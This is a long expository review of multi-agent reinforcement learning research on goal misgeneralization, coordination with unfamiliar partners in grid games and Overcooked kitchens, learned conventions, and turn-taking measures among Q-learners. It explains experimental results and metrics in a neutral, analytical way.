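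The case is less clear when the anti-expert is wrong from the start. In the small world, agents that had learned to follow later learned to experiment, while agents trained without an expert never did. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, which compares tuning with learning from scratch, this suggests that the agents that had learned to follow were at least partway to the capability. It is still an open question whether a little tuning would be enough in the larger worlds.

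"Follow the partner" is also a slightly inaccurate name for what the agent learned. In another plotted episode, the bot demonstrated an incorrect route and disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route with nobody to follow. The longer paper's "imitate demonstration" fits this episode better than "follow the red agent", the description in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022). The agent may have memorised either a path through space or an order of spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears, which would show which of the two it memorised.

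### A sound rule about trust

A more charitable reading is that the agent had learned a sensible rule about whom to trust. Every demonstrator it met in training knew the order, so it had no reason to expect a bad one. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) call the failure unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts. On this reading, the agent still had the goal of entering the correct spheres but wrongly believed that its partner knew the order.

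But a sound rule about trust should respond to evidence. Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a one in a million chance that its partner is misleading. Suppose also that an agent following a good partner gets a penalty at one sphere in ten, because of its own mistakes, while an agent following the anti-expert gets one at every sphere after the first. Each penalty then multiplies by ten the odds that the partner is misleading. The odds are about even after six penalties in a row and about 100 to 1 after eight, which is within two laps of five spheres. Even an extremely trusting agent should therefore give up on the anti-expert fairly soon if it uses its reward as evidence at all, but the real agent kept following as the penalties mounted.

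The agent could still have had the goal of visiting the correct spheres and trusted its partner completely, since training never rewarded doubt. But an agent that trusts its partner regardless of the evidence will make the same choices as one whose goal is to imitate, at least while there is someone to imitate. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem: several combinations of goal and reasoning fit the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require a choice between them. The behaviour fits imitation rather than visiting the correct spheres, so it is goal misgeneralization if the agent was capable of visiting them. In that case, the agent's trust in its partner is best treated as an explanation of how the wrong goal arose.

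The rule also works in few settings other than the training world. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023), a study of how people generalise about others' goals when choosing whom to imitate, points out that imitation learning in robotics typically assumes a single possible demonstrator, an assumption that quickly breaks down outside controlled environments.

A different objection is that the designers wanted an imitator. Their progress measure was high only for agents that benefited from the bot, and the 2023 paper uses the episode with the repeated wrong route as evidence that information really passes from bot to agent. The same paper also lists that episode as a safety problem. It still counts as goal misgeneralization, because the agent was rewarded only for correct spheres and both usual definitions compare behaviour with the reward. But the designers'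 aim affects how much we can learn from the case about training in general. A comment on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post accompanying the paper by Shah and colleagues, says that this example took "no coaxing at all". Nobody built the agent to demonstrate the failure, which makes it better evidence than the example with the moved coin. Still, the team had chosen tasks that kept the agent reliant on its partner, and training on reward alone might have produced this failure less often. In the small world, training without that choice of tasks eventually produced an agent that could do the task without its partner.

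### Following and cooperating

In training, the agent found its partner, kept up with it and remembered what it did. It relied on a cue, the partner's route, that had always coincided with reward, though an observer could mistake the behavior for a general ability to work with others.

Imitation could also be mistaken for reciprocity in a social dilemma. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that copies its partner's last move is playing tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy. An agent that had learned only to copy would fail in a game where players do well by choosing different actions, such as the version of the prize game in which neither player gets the prize if both reach for it.

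The sphere task contains no social dilemma. The bot is a script, and apart from any collisions, its score does not depend on what the agent does. The agent would therefore behave the same way whatever weight w it gave to the bot's score, so the case is no evidence for or against concern for others. The agent's behavior is closest to an environment-bound habit, though a flexible one, since the agent could imitate new routes in worlds it had never seen.

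### Less reliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues, who built the agent, and Shah and colleagues both suggest training with a wider range of partners. Bhoopchand and colleagues would include noisy experts and experts with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. Shah and colleagues warn that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety. For example, if every training partner were either right or wrong for a whole episode, an agent could learn to judge its partner during the first lap and trust it from then on, and the bot that switched routes halfway would still fool it.

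Noise alone may not be enough to stop an agent from following a misleading expert either. The original agent could work out and remember the correct route with up to 30 per cent noise in the expert's movements, even though it had never trained with noisy experts. It still followed an expert that took the wrong route.

Later work with other agents and tasks has tried to make social learning more selective. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) adds random noise to the policy of the expert that agents observe in training, to encourage them to learn that others may be wrong. In *Peer Learning* (2023), groups of agents learn from scratch and see which actions their peers recommend in their current situation. These groups isolated malicious peers, while honest agents that performed poorly could still help the others. This addresses the problem of the anti-expert more directly, but these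 agents were learning as a group, whereas the agent in the sphere world had to judge an unfamiliar partner within one episode, without further training.

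## Spatial conventions in a two-goal grid and in Overcooked kitchens

Agents can fail with new partners or on new maps even when they all earn the same reward and so have nothing to gain by defecting. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built a very simple shared-reward game, Dual Destination, for *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*.

### Two agents and two goals

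A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a small open grid, with two green goal squares equally far from both. Both agents can see the whole grid. Each agent loses 1 point on every step and earns 3 points on every step when the two stand on different goals. Ideal players each lose 3 points in the three steps it takes to reach the goals, then gain a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 191. Jha and colleagues divide scores by 200, so an ideal player gets 0.955.

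The game has two equally good solutions: red goes up and blue goes down, or the reverse. A pair that learns in self-play will settle on one of them, and then neither agent has any reason to try the other. Suppose a red agent from a "red up, blue down" run meets a blue agent from a "red down, blue up" run. Both go up. If they stay there, each loses one point on each of the 100 steps and finishes with −100 points. Either agent would gain by walking down to the empty goal, but neither has ever seen a partner head for its own square, so neither had a reason to learn how to respond. Jha and colleagues found that self-play agents coordinated badly with new partners even on the layout where they had trained.

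One common remedy is to train with many partners. In fictitious co-play, designers train a population of self-play agents, keeping copies from early and late in training, and then train one more agent to do well with all of them. This agent can learn a more flexible rule, such as "go up if the other goes down, and down if it goes up". In Dual Destination, it did better with new partners on the original layout but failed when the goals moved. Its partners varied, but they had all trained on the same layout, so it never saw a goal in a different place during training.

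Jha and colleagues instead kept a single partner and varied the layout. In their method, cross-environment cooperation, an agent trains in self-play with new starting squares and goals in each episode. They excluded the original layout from training, then tested the agents on it with separately trained partners. The agents scored 0.931, or about 186 points, which is what a pair would get by reaching the goals one or two steps late. On 100 other new layouts they scored 0.966, which is above the ideal score for the original layout, presumably because random placement often puts the agents closer to the goals.

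Varied layouts probably help with new partners because always moving in the same direction no longer earns any reward. The agent has to look for the goals, and it meets many positions that an unfamiliar partner might also produce. Memory also mattered. The networks could use earlier events in the episode, and a version that couldn't never reached a positive score.

The benefit shrank when the game had more solutions. In one variant, the agents could earn the reward on two green squares or on two pink ones, which makes four solutions. With new partners on the original layout, agents trained across layouts scored only 0.404, agents trained with a population of partners scored 0.251, and self-play agents scored 0.083. On new layouts the scores were 0.446, 0.005 and 0.004, in the same order. The agents trained across layouts could cope with moved goals, but they still earned less than half of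 the possible reward.

### More agents and more goals

Four agents can split four goals, one each, in 24 ways. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this setting on a fully visible grid of 25 squares, with all four starting in the centre. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with copies of themselves and 77 with separately trained partners. Fictitious co-play raised the average with separately trained partners to only 236.

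Kang and colleagues got much better results by changing how the training partners differed. They penalised the partners for entering certain states, such as those near a particular goal, so that the partners had to find other ways to divide the goals. The main agent received the ordinary reward, trained with these partners and with copies of itself, and scored 957 with new partners. This shows that agents can learn to fit in with almost any division of the goals, even though ordinary self-play gives them no reason to.

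Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks without colliding. The agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, the third agent covered landmark 3 in 99 per cent of the successful episodes.

Matiisen and colleagues then put this agent with two scripted partners that always went to fixed landmarks. When the partners left landmark 3 free, the group covered all three landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes, compared with 48 per cent for the original trio. The group succeeded in 5 per cent of episodes when landmark 1 was free and 2 per cent when landmark 2 was free. The agent could clearly navigate, so a lack of basic skill is unlikely to explain these failures. It seems to have learned "go to landmark 3", which worked when its partners left that landmark free. Shuffling the order of the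 agents in each training episode prevented them from relying on fixed roles, and they then did about equally well with trained and scripted partners.

### The kitchens

Much research on coordination with new partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery gives both players the same reward.

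There are five standard layouts. Cramped Room is a small room where either cook can do every job, so the main difficulty is staying out of each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, a barrier keeps each cook in its own half of the kitchen. Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit have a central block that the cooks can walk around, and in Counter Circuit they can also pass ingredients across it. Agents can more easily develop incompatible habits in these two layouts. For example, Jha and colleagues found that agents from one self-play run in Counter Circuit circled clockwise, agents from another circled counterclockwise, and agents from the two runs played badly together.

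To train agents across kitchens, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ layouts. It keeps only the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, then places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a delivery point where the cooks can reach them. It then adds a second set of these objects, places the cooks, and rotates about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees. In kitchens with a barrier, it puts one cook on each side so that the task stays solvable. If the objects are in the same places as in a kitchen reserved for testing, the program starts again.

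Jha and colleagues trained six agents of each type, each from a different random starting point. Every agent trained for 3 billion steps, which takes about five hours on one graphics processor at the program's top speed of 10 million steps a minute.

### New partners, new kitchens and people

On the five standard kitchens, the agents trained across layouts averaged about 131 points with separately trained partners, more than agents from any of the methods that had trained on those kitchens, including fictitious co-play and E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random while the agent learns to predict its actions. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained by fictitious co-play or E3T scored nothing, while those trained across layouts still made deliveries.

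Agents from separate training runs may score well together only because every run learned the same convention, such as always walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods. The agents trained across layouts did about as well in these pairings as those trained with a variety of partners, so a shared convention is unlikely to explain their scores.

However, the 100 test kitchens came from the same generator as the training kitchens. The generator reuses the walls of the five standard kitchens, so the agents had seen those floor plans many times with the objects in other places. The results show that agents can cope with rearranged kitchens, but provide little evidence about kitchens with a different floor plan or a different task.

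Agents trained across layouts did substantially better with new partners in a single kitchen after another 100 million steps of self-play there, but they did worse in other new kitchens.

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play 200-step rounds with the agents, half of them in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. Agents trained across layouts that included neither kitchen scored higher with people than agents trained on those kitchens by fictitious co-play, but lower than E3T. Participants still rated the cross-layout agents as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to play with than E3T, and these agents collided with people less often than any others.

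Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned a general norm of avoiding collisions. They also note that adapting to people who play badly can lower the score. Both points may help explain why the participants preferred a partner they scored lower with.

### Conventions that survive varied layouts

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, qualifies the idea that varied layouts produce general norms. Zhang and colleagues used a foraging game with two possible goals, in which both agents must stay on the same goal to earn a reward. Agents trained across layouts did well when the goals moved, but their scores fell when the partner was new. With new goals and a new partner together, they scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied partners and varied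 layouts.

The same kind of disagreement appeared in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues examined agents that had each trained in self-play across many kitchens. In one situation in Counter Circuit, an agent holding an onion stands just below a pot and faces left. Some agents tended to keep walking left, while others turned to the pot. Each choice can make sense with a partner who expects it.

Their new method uses such disagreements. It trains a population of agents across kitchens, then trains another agent with that population, again across kitchens. This agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner to some extent. Without the prediction task, it scored clearly lower with new partners. Jha and colleagues had earlier combined varied kitchens with E3T's partly random partners, but the resulting agent averaged only 28 points on the standard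 kitchens, against 131 for varied kitchens alone. Varying both kitchens and partners therefore helps only if the agent can still learn from the variety.

In tests with 73 people, again in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the new agents scored higher than all five other types tested. These included fictitious co-play and the earlier agents trained across layouts, but not E3T, which had done best with people in the study by Jha and colleagues.

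A drop in score is also an indirect way to measure conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) looks for them directly by finding situations in a card game where players' moves succeed more often than the literal content of their hints would predict. Blocking one such situation lowered the agents' score little more than blocking an equally common move at random, because some of the blocked moves reappeared in other situations. Blocking several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one alone added up to only 0.77. An agent may therefore depend on a convention more than blocking any single situation suggests.

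### Unfamiliar states

According to *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), many failures with new partners in the original Overcooked happen because the agent reaches states it never visited in training, a simpler cause than incompatible conventions. A new partner moves a little differently or at different times, which puts the agent in a state where it has not learned how to act.

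They illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several numbered buttons, which lights one bulb in a row. Button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. An even-numbered bulb means a cat whichever button Alice chose, so Bob can guess correctly with any partner in Alice's role.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play. Each pair did well together, but agents from different pairs did badly, because each Bob had learned about only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with a randomly acting Alice was right with all ten Alices. The failures between pairs looked like a clash of conventions, although Bob needed no convention to succeed.

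To test the explanation in Overcooked, they trained ten agents in each kitchen. At regular intervals they had every agent play with every other and saved every tenth state from those games. They then used the saved states as starting points for further self-play, so the agents never trained with each other. The table compares this method with ordinary self-play. "Own" is the average score with a copy of the same agent, and "other" is the average score with a separately trained one.

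| Kitchen | Ordinary: own | Ordinary: other | Varied starts: own | Varied starts: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts cut the total gap between the two scores across the five kitchens by a little over half. Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had hardly any gap to begin with. Of the other three kitchens, only Forced Coordination saw its gap nearly close, while gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remain.

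Scores with other agents improved more than these gaps suggest. In Coordination Ring they doubled, but the gap stayed large because self-play scores also rose. In both of the harder kitchens, no pairing failed completely any more. The remaining gaps could come from incompatible conventions or from states the agents had still not practised.

The extra practice may also have taught the agents something about each other's conventions, although they never trained together. The saved states came from games among the ten agents, and all ten then practised from the same collection. A state in which the partner is already halfway round the ring carries information about which way partners tend to go.

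### When the recipe is hidden

In OvercookedV2, the new version of the game, it is harder to succeed just by training on more states. The cooks see only the area around them, the recipe changes, and in some kitchens only one cook can see which soup to make. A wrong delivery can carry a 20-point penalty. In self-play, the cook who knows the recipe might put a certain ingredient on a counter as a signal, and its partner learns what that signal means. A cook from another training run may interpret the same signal differently.

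In the simplest kitchen of one type, the informed cook can also press a button that reveals the recipe, for a small penalty. Agents trained in ordinary self-play scored 154 with themselves and −55 with others. Varied starts changed these scores only to 156 and −17. Self-play favours private signals here because they avoid the penalty, even though the button would work with any partner who can read the recipe.

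Varied starts helped more in a kitchen where the second cook could infer the recipe from what the first put in the pot, raising the average score with other agents from 36 to 112. Any cook can infer something about the soup from an ingredient in the pot, but the meaning of an ingredient on a counter can depend entirely on the pair's own convention.

Arbitrary signals also cause problems for language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which a light can stand for a cat or for a dog, and either convention earns the maximum reward. Across the games in the study, programs written by language models did clearly better when paired with copies of themselves than with each other, because separately written programs used incompatible strategies.

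### Are these capability failures?

The CoinRun agent stayed competent when the coin was moved, even though it had never seen the coin in a new place during training. Poor coverage of states alone therefore does not make a failure a capability failure. To classify the failures in Overcooked, we need to know what the cooks do in states that are new to them.

Some publicly available Overcooked agents stopped doing anything useful when Gessler and colleagues played with them and left plates on several counters, as a human player might. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they already had every skill needed to make more soup. This is best described as a capability failure, because the behaviour does not fit any obvious goal.

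The zero scores in the 100 new kitchens are probably capability failures too, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish this. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned sequences such as walking to the third cell from the left and pressing the action button. An agent like that might wander around a new kitchen, or it might walk efficiently to the place where the pot used to be. The second case would be closer to what the CoinRun agent did. Telling the two apart would require looking at the agents' paths.

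Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable if it needs only a little tuning, but this standard does not settle the matter either. Gessler and colleagues varied the starts throughout training and kept the total number of steps the same, so their experiment doesn't show whether a short correction at the end would have been enough. The agents trained across kitchens improved after extra practice equal to about 3 per cent of their original training, but they could already cook in the kitchens concerned.

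Hidden recipes produce a different kind of failure. Gessler and colleagues saw some mismatched pairs stall and others repeatedly deliver the wrong soup. Delivering any soup takes many correct steps, so the pairs that delivered the wrong one had kept much of their skill. A cook that misreads its partner's signal may still be trying to make the right soup, and a mismatched convention explains its behaviour better than a wrong goal.

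Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They tested two kinds of sequence model that are supposed to adapt to a partner from a record of recent play, without further training. The models learned from games with 80 trained partners and were then tested with four types of scripted partner. In familiar kitchens, the two models averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, compared with 7.4 for an agent that acted at random. In new kitchens, they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, compared with 8.0 for the random agent. Neither model improved over more episodes with the same partner.

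In one kitchen, with the least helpful type of partner, the two models scored −18 and −23, while the random agent scored 0. A pair loses points there by delivering the wrong soup, so the models had evidently kept enough skill to lose points. In most familiar kitchens, the most self-sufficient partners earned about 40 points almost regardless of what the other cook did. Without the random agent for comparison, those scores could have been mistaken for cooperation. Jing and colleagues attribute the poor results in new kitchens to memorised features of the old ones. Larger models, longer records and information about the partner's actions did not solve the problem.

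### The rules of a task and the conventions of a pair

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, had earlier tried to make agents learn a game's rules separately from the conventions between its players. In their simplest game, two players each choose one of four levers without communicating, and both score a point if they choose the same good lever. In situation A only lever 1 is good, so the rules determine the answer. In situation B levers 2 and 4 are both good, so the players need a convention for choosing between them.

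Their agent has one network for the task and a separate one for each partner. The task network produces a probability g(a|s) for each action a in state s, together with a summary z that it passes to the partner networks. The network for partner i turns z into a second set of probabilities, pᵢ(a|z). The agent chooses actions with probabilities πᵢ(a|s) proportional to

g(a|s) × pᵢ(a|z)

Many pairs of networks could give the same product, so Shih and colleagues add a penalty that pushes g towards the average of the agent's policies with all its partners. If half the partners choose lever 2 in situation B and half choose lever 4, g should give each lever a probability of one half. In situation A, it should give lever 1 a probability of 1. When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps the task network and learns a new partner network. It can then play situation A correctly straight away, and in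 situation B it only has to learn which of the two levers the partner prefers.

The method adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives tested in this game, a block-placing task and a small version of the card game Hanabi. It needs some practice with each new partner, and the agent must be told which partner it is playing with. The agent could also attempt an altered task with old partners without further practice, by combining a retrained task network with the existing networks for those partners.

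People seem to carry conventions over in a similar way. Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of people play one version of the lever game five times and then a second version. On their first try at the second version, the pairs did much better in a situation that kept the same two good levers than in one with a new pair.

The distinction also helps connect the two explanations for failure with new partners. In Dual Destination, the first move depends on a convention, because up and down are equally good. But once blue has gone up and is staying there, red's only good choice is to go down. A red agent that stays beside blue for 100 steps is failing in a state where the rules determine the best move. Clashing conventions led it into that state, but most of the lost reward comes from not knowing how to act there. When a recipe is hidden, what a cook can see may not determine the best action, however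 many states it has practised.

### Shared payoffs and concern for others

None of these games can show whether an agent would give up reward to help its partner. If both agents receive the same reward r, an agent that gives its partner's reward a weight w maximises r + wr, or (1 + w)r. Any agent with w above −1 therefore ranks the outcomes in the same order. A selfish agent and a caring one have the same best policies, so a failure to coordinate is no evidence that either agent lacks concern for the other.

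The same applies to behaviour that looks considerate. The agents that made way for people in Overcooked may have avoided collisions because collisions usually delay both players. Deference can also come from the choice of training partners. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that agents trained with many inflexible partners become followers. They accept whatever convention the partner uses, even if the partner could have switched to one that was better for both. Two followers can also each wait for the other to commit to a convention.

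Sriraman and colleagues added training partners that could adapt to some conventions but not others. The resulting agents tried out better conventions for a few steps before giving way to their partner's. When some conventions earned more reward than others, these agents scored higher than agents trained by earlier methods when paired with adaptable partners, by 10 to 50 per cent, and up to 5 per cent lower with inflexible ones. They were less deferential and often more useful to their partners, but because the reward was shared, these results don't show whether they had any concern for their partners.

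A small change to Dual Destination could test for concern for the other agent. Suppose entering one goal gives red 5 points or blue 8, while entering the other gives either agent 1. Red plays with a scripted blue agent that always takes whichever goal red leaves. If red takes the better goal, red gets 5 points and blue gets 1; if red leaves it, red gets 1 and blue gets 8. A selfish red agent would take the better goal, while one with w above 4/7 would leave it to blue, provided it had learned what the goals were worth to each agent.

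## Shared direction and turn-taking in simple self-interested learners

Researchers usually have to infer a neural network's habits from its behaviour, as with the Overcooked agents that circled clockwise or counterclockwise. A simpler kind of Q-learner keeps its estimates in a table instead of a network, so researchers can read its habits directly, change one and run the agent again. Two studies from 2026 use such learners. In one, the agents learned a shared habit that their rewards did not require. In the other, they failed to learn to take turns, which would have benefited them all, and the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

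### Producers and free-riders on a ring

In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches. There were 448 producers, which constantly released a resource into the patch where they stood, and 192 free-riders, which only consumed it. These roles were fixed and the agents learned only where to move, so the experiment cannot show them learning to cooperate or defect.

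The resource spreads slowly to neighbouring patches. On a patch with n agents and a resource level of φ, each agent earns, per unit of time,

producer: 7φ − 1 − n/20

free-rider: 6φ − n/20

The payoff subtracts 1 for producing and n/20 for crowding. Each agent uses Q-learning to learn from its own payoff alone. At each decision it stays or moves one patch left or right. It observes how rich and how crowded its own patch is, and how each neighbouring patch compares on both measures. These six readings have three levels each, giving 3⁶ = 729 possible observations. After about 80,000 decisions per agent, Zhang and Zhao froze the Q-tables and ran the agents from new random positions.

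When only the producers learned and the free-riders moved at random, the producers gathered in dense clusters. The variance of the number of producers per patch divided by its mean, which is about 1 for random placement, reached 24.7. The producers had learned to seek out the resource. On a poor patch with one richer neighbour, they moved towards that neighbour 71 per cent of the time and away from it 8 per cent. A short rule that summarised this behaviour also produced clusters. When Zhang and Zhao edited the rule so that producers moved towards and away from the richer patch equally often, the clustering measure fell to 1.0.

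### A preference for one side

When both groups learned and the producers' learning rate was four times the free-riders', the clusters moved steadily around the ring. The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the numbers in the table. Zhang and Zhao tried two pairs of rates with this ratio and saw the movement in all ten training runs of each. Some populations went left and others right.

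The rules favour neither direction. Yet across all 50 trained populations that travelled, an average of 96 per cent of producers and 86 per cent of free-riders moved more often with the band than against it. Producers kept this preference even when the patches on both sides looked the same to them. Zhang and Zhao's explanation is that left and right stop being equivalent for an agent once the population around it has started to move.

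The agents might still have been chasing a moving peak of the resource, with the directional preference as a by-product. To check, Zhang and Zhao summarised each population's behaviour in a rule that kept left and right distinct. They then averaged the rule with its mirror image, so that an agent would respond to a richer patch on the left exactly as it would to one on the right. Of the 50 populations that had travelled, 49 still did so under the directional rule and none did under the symmetric one. The symmetric rule still produced strong clusters, with an average of 15.6, compared with 16.3 for the original policies.

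Because a summary of a policy can differ from the policy itself, they also changed how the agents used their original tables. At each decision, an agent had a one-half chance of acting as usual. Otherwise, it looked up the mirror image of what it saw and took the mirror image of the action it found there. This removes any preference for one side but keeps each agent's other habits. The number of new trials with travel fell from 49 of 50 to none for one pair of learning rates, and from 50 to 2 for the other.

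The mirror edit also makes the agents more erratic, which alone might have stopped the bands. As a control, Zhang and Zhao kept the original tables and added random actions, changing as many decisions as the mirror edit had. This stopped the bands in all but 4 of 50 trials for each pair of rates, but it also nearly destroyed the clusters, leaving values of 3.0 and 2.5, compared with 7.3 and 20.9 after the mirror edit. Adding less randomness weakened the clusters while most bands kept travelling. The directional preference is therefore the better explanation, although the control matched only the number of changed decisions, not the situations in which they occurred.

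Zhang and Zhao call the preference a directional convention, though "shared habit" is a safer description. The preference resembles the choice of sides in a corridor, where everyone benefits from passing on the same side, but it is unclear whether any agent benefits here. After the mirror edit, the agents' total payoff rose from 1,769 to 1,973 for one pair of rates and fell from 1,551 to 1,471 for the other. The study also did not measure what a single agent would earn by departing from the shared preference.

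The preference for one direction was not very stable either. In five longer training runs with one pair of rates, it reversed once per run. With the other pair, it formed, faded and reversed several times. Two copies of a population saved at different points in the same run could therefore travel in opposite directions.

The effect of a learned policy also depended on its partners. Zhang and Zhao replaced randomly moving free-riders with trained ones in two groups of producers. Among producers that had trained with these free-riders, clustering fell from 11.0 to 7.9. Among producers that had trained with random movers, clustering rose from 24.7 to 45.6 and the total payoff fell from 1,759 to 883. The free-riders' tables were identical in both tests, so a score from either group alone would have been a misleading guide to the other.

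### Worse than moving at random

Agents that moved at random earned about 2,199 in total. Zhang and Zhao tested 225 combinations of learning rates in which producers learned, and the average total was lower than the random agents' total in every one.

This is mostly because moving around can hardly raise the total benefit but can easily raise the loss from crowding. Producers make the same amount wherever they stand, and the agents consume nearly all of it. But n agents on one patch lose n/20 each, or n²/20 together, so two patches with ten agents each lose 10 points in total, while one patch with all twenty loses 20. When only the producers learned, they had a higher resource level than random movers (0.85 compared with 0.70), but their average payoff fell from 3.38 to 3.23. Each producer that moved to a richer patch made it more crowded for the others.

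Zhang and Zhao then subtracted a toll of (n − 1)/20 from each agent's reward during training, but not when measuring the results. The toll equals the total reward that the other agents on the patch lose to crowding because that agent is there.

| Who learned | Total without toll | Total with toll |
|---|---|---|
| Producers only | 1,759 | 2,038 |
| Both, at equal rates | 1,977 | 2,203 |
| Both, producers four times faster | 1,783 | 2,176 |

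The toll also stopped the travelling bands in the last of these conditions, but it worked less well when free-riders learned very slowly. In one such case it raised the total from 781 to only 1,617, and eight of ten populations still travelled.

The toll sets the weight w on others' rewards to 1 for the crowding that an agent causes directly. The agents trained with it spread out, but a selfish agent that disliked crowds twice as much would have the same best policies. This is because the toll and the agent's own crowding penalty add up to (2n − 1)/20, which is twice the original penalty minus a constant, and the constant does not affect which action is best. Watching agents on this ring therefore could not distinguish consideration for others from a stronger dislike of crowds. To do that, an experimenter would need a place where an agent's presence lowers the others' rewards but not its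 own.

The total payoff is also a poor guide to the shared direction. In the table, the untolled populations with 1,759 and 1,783 points earned nearly the same total, but none of the first travelled and all of the second did.

### One jar of honey

The second study, *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), is about turn-taking, the habit that all three agents in the prize example shared. In its Honey-Jar Game, n agents start each episode two steps from a single prize. In every round, each agent either moves one step closer or stays where it is, and the episode ends once any agent arrives. An agent that arrives alone gets 100 points. If several agents, but not all, arrive together, each gets 100/n points in one version and 100/n² in another. If all arrive together, nobody gets anything.

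The best pattern for the group is perfect alternation, in which each agent wins alone exactly once in every n consecutive episodes. The agents waste no points and all earn the same amount.

Reward fairness, a common score for such games, is the lowest total payoff divided by the highest. It does not depend on the order of events. Papadopoulos and colleagues' definition also excludes agents that earned nothing, so two agents that share every prize can score a perfect 1 while a third gets nothing.

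They propose six measures that take order into account. The main one, CALT, looks at every run of n consecutive episodes and gives each such window the score

(f/τ)² × [the sum of (n − Y) over the window's episodes] / [n(n − 1)]

Here f is the number of different agents that reached the prize in the window, τ is the total number of arrivals, and Y is the number of arrivals in a single episode. The first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when agents tie. CALT is the average over all windows, and perfect alternation scores 1.

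Suppose three agents play six episodes. A, B and C win in turn, then A and B tie, then C wins, then A. The first window (A, B, C) has three arrivals by three different agents, so the first factor is 1. Two agents do not arrive in each episode, so the second factor is (2 + 2 + 2)/6 = 1, and the window scores 1. The next window (B, C, tie) has four arrivals by three agents, so the first factor is (3/4)² = 0.5625. Only one agent does not arrive in the tie, so the second factor drops to (2 + 2 + 1)/6, and the window scores 0.469. The last two windows also contain the tie and score the same, so CALT, the mean of the four scores, is about 0.60.

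In an example with no ties, A wins three times in a row, then B wins three times, then C wins three times. Each earns 300 points, so reward fairness is 1, but CALT is only 0.30 because most windows have one or two winners.

### Learned play compared with chance

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained groups of Q-learners, each with its own Q-table and its own payoff as reward. In one version, agents saw only everyone's current position. In another, they also remembered who had won the previous episode. The table below gives CALT for agents with this memory and for agents that moved at random.

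| Agents | Random | Learned | Difference | Equivalent number taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.322 | −34% | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.142 | −60% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.062 | −74% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.047 | −68% | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.048 | −57% | 2.19 |

The last column converts the learned score into an equivalent number of perfectly alternating agents. If x of the n agents alternate perfectly and the rest never win, CALT is (x/n)². Ten learners with a score of 0.048 therefore scored about the same as a group in which two agents take turns and eight never win. The gap between learned and random play narrows after five agents, partly because random play gets worse as ties become more common.

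Unlike CALT, reward fairness was often above 0.9. With five agents, where CALT was furthest below chance in relative terms, reward fairness was 0.962. In one three-agent setting it was only 0.640, because one agent took part in fewer of the ties that gave a reward. CALT was about 0.14 there, much the same as in three-agent settings where reward fairness exceeded 0.9.

Random play also scores well on the usual measures. Two random agents collected 82 per cent of the available reward, and the one with fewer wins won 97 per cent as often as the other. A high fairness score is therefore no evidence that agents have learned to share.

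CALT also has limitations, because a group can beat random play on this measure while treating one member much worse than random play would. For example, if two of three agents alternate and shut out the third, the group scores (2/3)² = 0.44, which is better than chance.

Memory made little difference with up to five agents. With eight, CALT was 0.047 with memory and 0.025 without it. With ten, the group with memory did about as well as 2.19 agents taking turns, compared with 1.28 for the group without it. The difference was larger on a measure that credits only episodes with a single winner, where ten agents scored about 10 per cent below chance with memory and 92 per cent below without it.

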